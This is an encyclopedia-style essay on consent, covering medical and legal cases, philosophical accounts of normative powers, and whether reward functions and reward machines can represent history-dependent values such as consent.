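# Consent, and AI Systems That Can Shape It

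## What is consent, and when is it valid?

Consent is a person's agreement to let someone else do something that would otherwise wrong them. Surgery, sex, contracts, medical research and the use of personal data all depend on it, and one long tradition of political thought holds that the authority of governments does too. Philosophers and lawyers broadly agree about what consent does, but disagree about how much a person must understand for their consent to count, how free of pressure they must be, and whether consent matters for its own sake or only for the good results that tend to follow from asking.

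Suppose a surgeon removes a benign growth from each of two patients, and both leave the hospital in better health. The first patient discussed the operation beforehand and agreed to it. The second had come in for something else, and the surgeon noticed the growth while the patient was under anesthetic and removed it without asking anyone. Most people would think the surgeon owes the second patient an apology, even though the medical result was the same. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, a chapter on medical ethics, explain the difference by the patient's right not to be cut. A patient who consents gives up that right toward this surgeon, which turns what would have been an assault into treatment.

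The two endings differ slightly because the first patient remembers agreeing. To remove that difference, suppose the anesthetic erases both patients' memories of the day, the hospital loses both files, and the surgeon, who does hundreds of these operations, forgets which patient was which. Both cases now end in the same *state*, the condition of the world at a moment. They still differ in their *history*, the whole sequence of states and actions that led there. A value is *history-dependent* if it can rank two histories differently even though they end in the same state. Anyone who still thinks the first operation was better than the second holds a history-dependent value.

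*Assent* is saying or signaling yes, such as by nodding, signing a form, or holding out an arm for a needle. *Valid consent* is assent that meets the conditions for changing what others are permitted to do. In an example from DeGrazia and Millum, a patient who signs a consent form believing it is a petition has assented but has not given valid consent.

Valid consent changes a *directed duty*, a duty that one person owes to another in particular. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, gives the example of a promise to help a friend, Stephanie, move house. Someone who breaks that promise does wrong and also wrongs Stephanie, whereas someone who cuts down a redwood just for fun may do wrong without wronging anybody. A surgeon owes the patient a duty not to cut them, and the patient, not the hospital or the patient's brother, can lift that duty by consenting. Philosophers call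 the ability to lift a duty with a mere word a normative power, and how it works is a separate puzzle.

### The conditions of validity

Lists of the conditions vary in length, but competence, information and voluntariness appear on nearly all of them.

A person is competent to make a decision if they can understand what they would be allowing and weigh it by their own values. DeGrazia and Millum describe a woman with moderate dementia and breast cancer. She recognizes her family and has preferences, but thirty seconds after her doctor explains something, she cannot recall the details. She might well nod at a treatment plan, but that would not authorize it. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) stress in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that competence depends on the task. A patient may be able to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or be incompetent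 during a manic episode and competent the rest of the year. Competence also comes in degrees, with no natural break, so any institution that sorts people into competent and incompetent has to choose where to draw the line.

DeGrazia and Millum use two cases to explain how much information valid consent requires. In the first, Diego has a sore neck and agrees to let a friend crack it. The friend, unaware of the danger, twists the neck past its safe range, and the next day Diego cannot turn his head. In the second, an osteopath offers to do the same thing and knows the danger but doesn't mention it. Diego has the same beliefs in both cases, yet his consent to the friend seems valid, if foolish, and his consent to the osteopath does not. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that the information condition mostly applies to the person asking for consent, who must disclose whatever they know about the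 act that seems relevant to the decision and that the other person would reasonably expect to hear. The person who agrees need only understand that they are consenting, how one signals consent in this setting, and what the other party may now do.

That is a thin requirement, and Faden and Beauchamp also require substantial understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives a case that supports them. A doctor gives an excellent explanation, then notices that the patient has misunderstood a serious risk. The doctor surely ought to try again, even though nobody has deceived the patient. Early-stage cancer trials support the thin view. Their participants often overestimate their own chances of benefit, so if valid consent requires good understanding, many of them have not validly consented, including some whose enrollment fits their values well. The thin view can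 probably account for the doctor's duty to try again, because DeGrazia and Millum also recognize a separate, weaker duty to help people choose well. It has more trouble accounting for the feeling that a patient who badly misunderstood the risk has not really agreed to take it.

Consent is not voluntary when someone else illegitimately controls the decision. For example, a woman might agree to a medical procedure because her husband wants it and she is afraid of what he will do if she refuses. Her consent is invalid even if she is competent, knows everything about the procedure, and has a surgeon who has threatened nobody. It is much harder to determine which other influences, such as lies, emotional pressure and very tempting offers, also make consent invalid in this way.

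A. John Simmons adds, in *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), that the person must intend to consent and that what they consent to must be acceptable. For example, most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists as an open question whether giving consent takes some outward behavior or only a state of mind. None of these conditions depends on whether the decision is a good one. People can validly consent to a lip piercing they will regret, and a patient whose doctor lied to them has not validly consented, even if the treatment is the best one for them.

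### Scope, withdrawal and waiver

Valid consent permits only the acts it covers. The classic illustration is an American case from 1905, *Mohr v. Williams*. A woman in St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon found the right ear in better shape than expected and the left in worse, and operated on the left. Her family doctor was in the room and did not object. Justice Brown held that a patient's agreement authorizes the surgeon "to the extent of the consent given, but no further", and that the skill of the operation was no defense to battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without permission.

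The scope of consent is harder to determine when nobody foresaw a later use. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a researcher who collected blood samples for diabetes research and ten years later wants to search them for genes linked to heart disease and mood disorders. They would first ask what the donors could reasonably have taken the consent form to cover. If it did not cover the new study, the researcher should go back to the donors if practicable. If not, going ahead still wrongs them, and only research valuable enough to outweigh that wrong could justify it.

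People can also normally withdraw their consent. Mondaq's *Health and medical practitioners not liable for failing to disclose unusual risks* says that Ontario's Health Care Consent Act of 1996 lets a patient do so at any time. Participants in medical research likewise have a right to leave a study whenever they like. A person's refusal counts even if they have agreed three times before. Withdrawing consent ends the permission from then on, but it doesn't make what the surgeon did an hour earlier wrong.

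Consent is itself a waiver of a right, such as the right not to be cut. People may also want to waive the protections that surround consent, as when a patient says "spare me the details and do what you think best". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is fairly easy to accept as long as the patient can ask for the details again later. Some rights may be impossible to waive, plausibly including the right to leave a clinical trial. Most bioethicists disapprove of blanket permission, but Faden and Beauchamp think a patient could, in an unusual case, authorize a physician to make every decision.

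### Informed consent as a principle and as a procedure

For most of the history of medicine, doctors did not see informing patients as part of their job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a Hippocratic instruction to "conceal most things from the patient". Early twentieth-century judges protected the patient's body, as in the ear case, but they mainly asked whether the patient had said yes. The demand that people also understand what they are agreeing to became prominent through research. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) set out principles for experiments on human beings, in response to the experiments Nazi doctors had carried out on prisoners. Its first principle makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and defines it as requiring legal capacity, a choice free of force, fraud and duress, and enough knowledge to decide.

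Disclosure in ordinary clinical care followed in 1957, when a California court said in the Salgo case that informed consent requires full disclosure of the facts. In 1966 the US Food and Drug Administration added a definition of consent, partly adapted from the Nuremberg Code, to its rules for drug trials. From the 1970s on, philosophers wrote extensively about what makes consent valid, and most grounded the requirement for consent in autonomy, a person's authority over their own life.

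Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has come to mean two things. In the first sense, it is an autonomous authorization. A patient or research subject intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders, as a child submits to a school principal's spanking, has assented without authorizing anything. In the second sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies the rules of the hospital, the regulator or the court.

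Either kind of consent can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her badly injured twin after long discussion with the transplant team. She has expected the question for years and fully understands her decision. But the age of consent for surgery in her state is twenty-one, so she has not consented in the second sense, and her parents sue. The reverse can happen under a North Carolina statute they cite, which treats a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. The form counts even if nobody told the patient anything, as long as a reasonable person would have agreed if properly informed. Similarly, Mondaq reports that a Canadian practitioner who fails to disclose a risk may escape liability if a properly informed person would have consented anyway.

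The gap is partly deliberate, because a court needs a test it can apply after the event, and it is easier to establish what the doctor said than what the patient understood. So the law requires doctors to disclose what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or, under the most demanding standard, what this particular patient would want to know. For Faden and Beauchamp, one set of rules is better than another, other things equal, if it yields more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer people like Carol, and accepts fewer signatures that authorize nothing. There was plenty of room for improvement when they wrote. Hospital staff called collecting the signature "consenting the patient". In a survey of the American public, 21 percent said they did not know what "informed consent" meant, and one of the most common answers was that it meant letting the doctor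 do whatever is best.

### Wronging someone without harming them

Harming people means, roughly, leaving them worse off, while wronging them means breaching a duty owed to them. If surgery goes badly for a patient who validly agreed to the risk, the patient is harmed but not wronged. People can also be wronged without being harmed, which is the possibility that matters for the second patient in the opening example. A court has considered a case of this kind.

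On June 30, 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, unconscious and bleeding heavily after a head-on collision. A nurse found a signed card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness and refusing blood transfusions under any circumstances. The emergency doctor, David Shulman, knew what the card said but gave her blood because he believed she would otherwise die. She recovered well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith, and that the transfusions may well have saved her life, but ruled that they were a battery and awarded her $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

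Shulman had worried that Malette might have changed her beliefs, signed under pressure from her family, or never learned the risks of refusing blood. These doubts about voluntariness and information would have been good reasons to question her consent if she had agreed to a transfusion. But the trial judge held that the right to refuse treatment does not depend on understanding the risks of refusal. A refusal leaves in place the surgeon's duty not to treat without consent, so it has to meet fewer conditions than consent does.

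Malette's $20,000 was for mental distress, which is a harm, but the distress determined only the amount she received. The liability came from the touching itself. The court in the ear case made the same distinction. The benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith could reduce the damages but could not make the operation lawful. *Surgeon's Liability for Operation Without the Patient's Consent*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, states the general rule that the surgeon is liable even if the operation succeeds and greatly benefits the patient. In the opening example, the second patient never finds out, so there is no distress to point to.

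Someone who cares only about results can still object to the second operation on the ground that surgeons who behave like this will destroy the public's trust in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that this fully explains why the operation is wrong. First, the operation still seems wrong even if nobody could ever discover it. Second, if lost trust were the only problem, the people wronged would be future patients, but the obvious victim is the patient who was operated on. Both reasons rely on intuitions about cases, which a determined opponent can dismiss as merely a useful habit.

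Jonker answers that opponent by describing what being wronged involves in practice. The person wronged is the one who should receive an apology and redress, and who has the power to forgive. The hospital's director could not have forgiven the doctor on Malette's behalf, however pleased the director was with the outcome. On Jonker's account, the injury lies partly in a failure of recognition, meaning a failure to show proper sensitivity to Malette's interests. A community that tracked only good and bad outcomes would have no way to repair that injury.

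### The asker's influence on the answer

These cases all leave out any influence the surgeon has on the patient's answer. In practice, the person who wants a yes usually chooses the wording, the timing, and which facts come last. DeGrazia and Millum describe an experiment in which patients in a clinic's waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure to widen a narrowed artery, and then said whether they would have it if their doctor advised it. Both videos described the same risks, but one ended by stating that 99 percent of patients have none of these complications, and the other that one patient in a hundred has them. When the procedure's only purpose was to relieve chest pain, significantly more patients said they would have it after watching the video with the 99 percent figure.

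The choice was hypothetical, and real patients might be more attentive. Still, neither video contained a false statement, nobody made a threat, and viewers were equally competent after either ending. By the usual tests, consent given after either video looks valid, although some of the people who agreed after the first would have refused after the second. A doctor has to describe the risk somehow, and one who knows about the experiment also knows which wording gets more agreement.

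## How can a yes change what is permitted when the result is the same?

Whichever wording a doctor chooses, once the patient says yes, an operation that would have been an assault no longer is one, even though the growth and the scalpel haven't changed. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared this to magic, because with a nod people can release others from obligations that had barred them from acting. In a line that Simons quotes in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Hurd writes that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

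### Changing duties and changing facts

People usually change what others ought to do by changing the facts or pointing them out. *Permissive consent* (Manson, 2016) gives the example of two people out walking, one of whom tells the other, who is holding an umbrella, that the rain has stopped. The second person now has a reason to take the umbrella down, but only because dry weather was already a reason to do so. A colonel who orders soldiers to attack, by contrast, intends them to have a new duty simply because they recognize that intention. The colonel could give the order equally well with a shout, a wave or a code phrase.

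A patient who consents to surgery changes the surgeon's duty without changing the medical facts, whereas a growth that turns malignant gives the surgeon a new reason to operate by changing those facts. In 1972, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz brought the term *normative power* into philosophy for the ability to change duties in this way, generalizing from legal powers such as the power to make a will. Lewinsohn (2024) explains in *The 'natural unintelligibility' of normative powers* that Raz required the change to come about "normatively and not causally". Someone who talks a friend into making a promise helps cause an obligation, but the friend exercises the power. People who promise or consent exercise it by declaring a duty changed. Becoming a parent also directly creates a duty, to feed the child, but is not an exercise of this power because the duty arises whether or not the parent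 meant to acquire it.

In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) doubts that the usual explanations leave anything special about normative powers. Suppose one moral principle gives anyone who promises to wash a car a reason to wash it, and another gives anyone who punches a person in the nose a reason to make amends. People are equally free to promise and to punch, and in both cases the principle fixes what follows. Chang concludes that such principles cannot explain how our reasons are distinctively "up to us", and looks for a metaphysical explanation instead. The surgeon can ignore this dispute, since the patient's yes permits the operation either way. The dispute matters more when someone else has engineered the yes. If a yes is just one more event that triggers a principle, the principle itself has to specify why it matters who caused the event.

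### What the yes removes

Consent does not always make a wrong act right. In *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, Healey (2018) gives the example of two surgeons, Steve and Sally, who freely agree to have sex with each other, and do so when both should be in the operating theater saving Zack's life. Their consent clearly makes an important difference, but what they do is still wrong.

Healey argues that consent cancels a directed duty, meaning a duty owed to a particular person. Steve has a right to control who touches him, so Sally owes him a duty not to touch him, and his consent cancels that duty. She then has a *directed permission*, meaning that she does not wrong Steve by touching him. She may still wrong Zack, because Steve has no power to lift Zack's claim on her. Similarly, someone who has permission to eat a friend's salad may still wrong a third person by eating it if they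 promised that person they wouldn't. There may also be duties that nobody in particular can lift, such as a duty not to destroy great works of art. If so, burning a masterpiece may be impermissible even if its owner consents.

Even the person who consented may still have a complaint. Suppose a patient tells a surgeon to perform either of two procedures, and the surgeon picks the one she believes is worse for the patient. The patient has released the surgeon from the duty not to cut, but not from the separate duty of care.

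Healey gets from duties to permissibility with another of Raz's ideas, the *protected reason*. The surgeon's duty not to cut combines a reason not to cut with a reason to disregard certain considerations in favor of cutting, such as that the operation would improve the patient's health or that the patient would be a perfect test case for a new technique. The duty also stands in for the interests that justify it, such as the patient's interest in running their own life, so that the surgeon doesn't count those interests twice. Consent removes this protected reason, so the surgeon may now appeal to the health benefit and has to weigh the pain and risk directly.

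This gives a fairly precise answer for the paired operations, in which both patients lost a benign growth but only one had agreed. Both patients benefited equally, but only the surgeon who had consent was entitled to use that benefit as a justification. Consent allows the other reasons for operating to count again. It is not itself a reason to operate, just as agreeing to have your knee touched doesn't give anyone a reason to touch it.

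*Victimless Conduct and the Volenti Maxim* (Dempsey 2013) had proposed nearly the reverse, that consent gives an *exclusionary permission*, a permission to disregard reasons that come from the consenter's well-being. If a boxer agrees to take a punch, the opponent may disregard the boxer's pain, whereas on Healey's account the opponent now has to weigh it. Healey objects that a setback to someone's well-being is neither sufficient nor necessary for needing their consent. Someone who buys the last cinema seats may set back the interests of a student who needed to see the film, but doesn't need the student's consent. Someone who secretly borrows a neighbor's car, does no damage and refills the tank does need the neighbor's consent, though the neighbor is no worse off. Healey concedes that Dempsey might escape the objection from the car example by counting an interest in other people not using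 one's property as part of well-being. But Dempsey would then have to explain why we have such an interest, and the obvious explanation is that we have a right.

The two accounts also disagree about motives. Dempsey holds that consent does not make an act permissible if the person acting is insensitive to it or acts for sadistic reasons. On this view, a surgeon who would have operated without consent still wrongs a patient who gave it. On Healey's account, the patient's consent cancels the surgeon's duty not to operate, whatever the surgeon would have done without it, although Healey is inclined to think the surgeon must at least register the consent.

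### A skeptic about the whole idea

Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, denies that consent changes what is permitted. Suppose a client agrees to a large facial tattoo that will be painful, expensive, ugly and permanent, and that they will enjoy only briefly. The reasons against it are decisive. A client who doesn't see that lacks relevant knowledge, and one who sees it and agrees anyway is irrational and so not competent. Either way, their consent is invalid. If the reasons favor the act, it is already permitted, so consent changes nothing. Hurtig still wants laws that require consent, because they protect people from one another's selfishness and mistakes.

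The argument depends on a very demanding idea of competence. Hurtig defends it by pointing out that depression and drunkenness count against competence because they tend to make people irrational. But people are competent if they can weigh a decision, even if they sometimes do it badly. If every bad decision were incompetent, nobody could validly agree to a lip piercing they will regret.

Hurtig's second argument is about a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a lifesaving transfusion. A reason against transfusing would have to be strong enough to outweigh a life, and Hurtig argues that if such a reason exists independently of the patient's consent, it should still exist after the patient agrees. But a debt exists before the lender has thought about forgiving it, and the lender can still cancel it by forgiving it. A right to refuse treatment could work the same way.

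### Silent willingness and an insincere yes

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to cancel a duty. Hurd holds that consent is the mental state of intending the other person's act. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agrees that consent is mental but doubts that anyone can intend someone else's act, and adds that people who have consented are often relieved when the other person doesn't go ahead. Alexander thinks that to consent is to give up one's moral objection. Communicative theorists such as John Kleinig hold that no permission exists until the other person has received the message. Manson holds that the consenter must perform some outward act, intending to change the other person's reasons by getting that person to recognize this very intention. The other person need not actually recognize it.

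Three cases show where these views differ. Hurtig imagines a patient who is lucid and willing to have an operation but paralyzed and unable to speak. Manson imagines an employee who has bought a vintage motorcycle and believes it doesn't run. To curry favor, the employee invites the boss to ride it, though they would refuse permission if they thought it worked. It does work, and the boss rides it. In Manson's other case, a motorcycle owner leaves a friend a note offering the bike, and the friend takes it without seeing the note.

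| What consenting is | Willing patient who cannot speak | Insincere offer to the boss | Unread note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mental state | Consent | No consent | Consent |
| A message that gets through | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| An act that aims at recognition | No consent | Consent | Consent |

Defenders of the mental view soften its verdicts by distinguishing wronging someone from being blameworthy. On their account, a surgeon who operated on the silent patient without evidence of willingness would be blameworthy but would not wrong the patient. They also point to abandoned property. If a traveler decides not to go back for a bag left at the airport, whoever takes it doesn't wrong the traveler, even though the traveler told nobody. Manson replies that abandoning a bag gives up one's right against everyone, while consent permits a particular person to do a particular thing.

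The insincere offer is harder for defenders of the mental view to explain. They might say that the employee consented on the condition that the motorcycle runs, but the employee's plan rested on its not running, so it would be odd for the employee to have intended that condition. Manson compares the offer to an insincere bet, which people still have to pay when they lose. The mental view also has an awkward result when someone is willing but says no. Manson describes a woman who wants a suitor to kiss her hand but refuses because a richer suitor is watching, and the first suitor kisses it anyway. On the mental view, he is blameworthy but has not wronged her, which gives her refusal remarkably little authority.

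The unread note counts against the strict communicative view, and so does Hurtig's example of a host who posts a letter on Monday inviting a friend to stay. The friend reads it on Wednesday, but it would be strange to say that the host consented on Wednesday. Manson's view fits these cases best, though it implies that the silent patient cannot consent.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, tries to do better by distinguishing two grades of consent. In his example, a parent sees on a security camera that their estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. Not wanting him to become a thief, the parent silently waives the claim to the money. Renzo thinks this is consent, but a *defective* kind, which leaves the other person owing something, such as an apology or an explanation. He thinks full consent also requires the other person to be sensitive to the consenter's willingness.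 Renzo admits that intuitions about the son differ, so he argues from the purpose of the power to consent.

### Why anyone should have this power

The usual answer is autonomy. Rights over one's body keep others out, but a person who could never waive them could not go to the dentist, hug a friend or play football. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls this the Gate Opener Model and distinguishes two kinds of control it might involve: control over what others do, and control over whether they wrong you by doing it. Renzo adds that the person asking also has a stake, because to avoid wrongdoing they need to know what they may do.

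Suppose now that the asker can control the answer. The gate still opens only with a yes, but it opens whenever the asker wants, so the person has lost the first kind of control. They keep the second kind only formally, because the asker in effect decides which duties the asker owes.

Another approach grounds the power in people's interests more broadly. In its simplest version, an act wrongs someone by setting back one of their interests. This version cannot easily explain an example of Arthur Ripstein's that Healey (2017) discusses in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*. A stranger lets himself into your house without damaging the lock and naps in your bed, wearing a hairnet and lint-free pajamas. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you. Healey suggests that interests matter indirectly, by determining which general principles people could reasonably reject. Your interest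 in privacy lets you reject a principle that allows strangers to use your bed, so the stranger wrongs you by breaking the rule against it, even if this particular nap does you no harm.

On the simple version, an asker who controlled the other person's answer, and always used that control for that person's good, would seem to do nothing wrong. But on the indirect version, people could object to a principle that allowed this, because their rights would no longer protect them from any asker capable enough to control their answers.

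Owens (2011), in *The possibility of consent*, grounds the power of consent in a *permissive interest*, which is people's interest in having certain acts count as wrongs against them until they say otherwise. People can have this interest without caring whether the act happens. Renzo gives the example of lending a friend your car, which can express affection whether or not the friend ever drives it. Healey objects that Owens assumes what needs explaining. If Sally claims that singing a nursery rhyme wrongs someone on another continent, adding that this person has an interest in the song not being sung doesn't help. She would have to show how the singing makes that person's life worse.

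Owens also holds that permissive interests can make an act a wrong only where suitable social conventions exist. Healey finds this implausible for rape, although Owens recognizes a separate wrong there that does not depend on convention. If the person asking controlled the answer, the wording of Owens's formula would still be satisfied, since the act would be a wrong until the other person declared otherwise. But Owens derives the formula from a broader interest in controlling our own and other people's obligations, and that interest would not be met.

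Healey's own proposal, the Relational Model, starts from a married couple. Mary has both kinds of control, since she can put up a physical barrier whenever Ted tries to have sex with her against her will, and she also decides whether he would wrong her. Yet Ted does not treat her consent as a reason for or against anything, and only the barrier stops him. Healey argues that Ted should also let her consent constrain what he decides to do, and that both of them should know that he does. Healey makes this claim mainly about sex and friendship, but it plausibly extends to a surgeon and a patient who have just met. It may fit arm's-length business less well.

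An asker who has already settled on the outcome and then causes the other person to say yes respects that person's answer no more than Ted does. On the Relational Model, the problem is how the asker deliberates, so an asker who could control the answer but doesn't might still stand in the right relationship, provided the other person could know this. Whether being very good at persuasion amounts to controlling the answer is a separate question.

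Renée Bolinger, whose argument Healey recounts, emphasizes risk. If an operation were permissible only when the patient had a stable, autonomous desire for it, a careful surgeon might refuse to operate for fear of misreading the patient. Consent lets the patient take on that risk by giving a publicly recognized sign, and Bolinger thinks such a sign usually suffices whatever the patient's private attitude. This makes ordinary cooperation much easier, but it also means that someone who can get another person to give the sign could create their own permission, unless some further condition rules that out.

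### What a yes cannot permit

*When Consent Doesn't Work* (Hyams 2011) distinguishes limits on what people can consent to from limits that depend on how they came to consent. The first kind may include torture, slavery and being killed for a trivial reason. In an extreme case, a German court in 2003–4 tried Armin Meiwes, who had eaten a willing victim. Hyams thinks paternalism explains these limits well, because such acts are almost never good for the person who agrees to them. Paternalism also explains why a little girl can validly agree to buy a chocolate mouse but not to have surgery. Those who dislike paternalism could say instead that the victim's consent cancels the duty owed to the victim, but that the act is still wrong because it breaches some other duty, as with the burned masterpiece.

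Paternalism does not explain why threats invalidate consent, because a person who hands over a bicycle at gunpoint may well be making an excellent decision. Hyams therefore appeals to two principles about rights. People should not gain from violating someone's rights or threatening to, and victims should not lose from it. If the consent were valid, the gunman would gain the right to the bicycle and the owner would lose it. To prevent both, we treat the consent as ineffective, so the gunman has no right to use the bicycle.

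Either principle is enough by itself. Suppose Alan wants Charlie's hammock, threatens to punch Betty if she offers more than £2 for it, and then buys it for £3. Nobody threatened Charlie, but his consent still fails, because otherwise Alan would profit from the threat to Betty.

A violation must also cause the consent in a particular way to undermine it. A man who is attacked in the street may go home shaken, be comforted by his partner and end up having sex that neither would otherwise have wanted that evening. The attack helped cause their consent, yet both consented validly. Hyams suggests that a violation undermines consent only when it makes the consent involuntary, for instance by leaving the person no reasonable alternative.

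On these principles, an asker who could control the answer without violating anyone's rights would still get valid consent, unless the consent failed on some other ground. Whether consent is valid therefore depends heavily on which rights people have against being influenced. Hyams describes a company that sells farmers maize seed without telling them that it will ruin their soil within five years. The farmers' consent is valid if buyers have a right only against false statements, but not if they also have a right to important facts that the seller knows.

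## Can a utility function represent the value of consent?

Economists and computer scientists often describe a goal with a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to better outcomes. A utility function can represent the value of valid consent if an outcome includes how things came about, but it provably can't if an outcome is only the final state of the world.

### Why end states are not enough

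In the earlier example, two patients each had a benign growth removed, one with consent and one without, and every memory and record of the difference then vanished. The end states, s₁ and s₂, are identical by stipulation, so u(s₁) = u(s₂) for any function u. No function of end states can therefore rank the operation with consent above the one without. The same is true when outcomes are uncertain, because two acts that lead to the same end states with the same probabilities have the same expected utility.

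A physicist might object that two different histories never end in exactly the same state, since the first patient's "yes" must have disturbed some air molecules. A utility function could give a higher number to states with those disturbances. But the number would then depend on the traces of consent, and an operation done without consent would score just as well if someone forged them.

Scoring each step along the way doesn't solve the problem either. This is how *reinforcement learning* works, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows) and not on anything earlier. Suppose a patient answers yes or no and then goes to sleep. The surgeon, who sees the same sleeping patient either way and has no record of the answer,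 operates or doesn't. The total score is the reward for the answer plus the reward for what the surgeon does. If the patient said yes, operating should score higher than not operating:

reward(yes) + reward(operate) > reward(yes) + reward(leave alone)

The reward for the answer cancels, so reward(operate) must exceed reward(leave alone). If the patient said no, then by the same reasoning reward(leave alone) must exceed reward(operate), and no choice of numbers satisfies both.

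### Adding a memory of the answer

The obvious fix is to include the patient's answer in the state. The state becomes a pair (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is whether the patient agreed. The two operations now end in different states, (s, agreed) and (s, not agreed), so u can give them different numbers.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method for adding this kind of memory. A reward machine has a finite number of states and moves between them as events happen. The reward at each step depends on both the machine's current state and what the agent does. In the paper's running example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. Reaching the office earns nothing unless the machine is in the state that means "has coffee".

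A reward machine for the surgeon could look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Surgeon asks | Asked | 0 |
| Asked | Patient agrees | Agreed | 0 |
| Asked | Patient refuses | Refused or withdrawn | 0 |
| Agreed | Patient withdraws | Refused or withdrawn | 0 |
| Refused or withdrawn | Surgeon asks again | Asked | 0 |
| Agreed | Surgeon operates | Acted with consent | +1 |
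| Not asked, Asked, or Refused or withdrawn | Surgeon operates | Acted without consent | −10 |

Removing the growth is the same physical change in the last two rows, but it earns +1 in one and −10 in the other. The reward is therefore not Markov over physical states alone, but it is Markov over pairs of a physical state and a machine state, because each pair contains everything the reward depends on. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any way of behaving earns the same expected total reward whether we treat the problem as the original environment plus a machine or as an ordinary decision problem over the pairs, so standard learning algorithms work on it without modification.

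The machine handles withdrawal correctly, because withdrawing consent does not cancel the reward for an earlier, permitted act. Representing the scope of consent takes more states. For the patient in St. Paul who agreed to an operation on her right ear only, the machine would have to record permission for each ear separately, which makes four combinations. With ten possible procedures, there are 1,024.

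A reward machine cannot enforce every rule, because it has a finite number of states and so cannot keep an unlimited count. It can enforce "ask at most three times", but if the number of conversations is unlimited, it cannot enforce "operate only if the patient has said yes more often than no".

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as "patient agrees". Toro Icarte and colleagues assume a labeling function that detects events in the environment and passes them to the machine. If the function outputs "agrees" whenever a form is signed, the machine tracks assent. To track valid consent, the function would have to check that the patient was competent, informed and free of illegitimate control, and the machine's arithmetic can't contribute to that check.

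### What no reward can express

The sleeping patient is an instance of a general result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can communicate to a learning agent through a Markov reward over a given set of states. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, and a ranking of histories. For each, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can express.

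One of their examples resembles the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR). An agent has the same two actions available in each of two states and must choose a different action in each. The acceptable policies are action 1 then action 2, and action 2 then action 1. Suppose the agent visits both states whatever it does, so that each contributes separately to the total reward. Together, the two acceptable policies use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same combined value. If each acceptable policy has the highest possible value V, the unacceptable ones also add up to 2V, and since neither can exceed V, both equal V. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

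A similar problem arises when a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot's state is only its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

These failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward function could express some of the sets. The fraction that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that, given a description of the environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments and no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know which hospital a robot will work in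 may have no suitable reward to give it.

All of this concerns rewards over a fixed set of states. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, instead started from preferences over histories and asked when maximizing reward can capture them. Their first four conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness*: any two prospects are comparable, even if only as equally good.
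- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A utility function over histories can represent any preferences that satisfy these four axioms. To turn it into a reward, the designer can reward the agent at each step by the amount that step changed the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So a reward can in principle represent the value of consent as long as that value satisfies the four axioms, but calculating the reward at each step may require remembering the whole history so far.

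Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, in addition to the other four. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by some factor from 0 to 1, and that factor can depend only on the step. An earlier event can therefore weaken or erase a preference, but it cannot reverse one. But a patient's refusal does reverse a preference. Under the axiom, if operating is better than leaving the patient alone, it must remain at least as good after the patient says no, and if it is worse, it cannot become better after the patient says yes. The consent machine avoids this by replacing "operates" with either "operates with permission" or "operates without permission", so that an earlier event no longer has to reverse a preference.

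Absolute rules violate a different axiom, continuity. Suppose a surgeon has lost a patient's consent form and isn't sure whether the patient agreed. If the reward is +1 for operating with consent, −10 for operating without it, and 0 for doing nothing, operating is worthwhile when the chance that the patient agreed is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises that threshold to about 99.9 percent, but no finite penalty raises it to certainty. Continuity requires some gamble between a permitted operation and an unpermitted one to be exactly as good as leaving the patient alone, but no such gamble exists for someone who accepts no risk of operating without consent.

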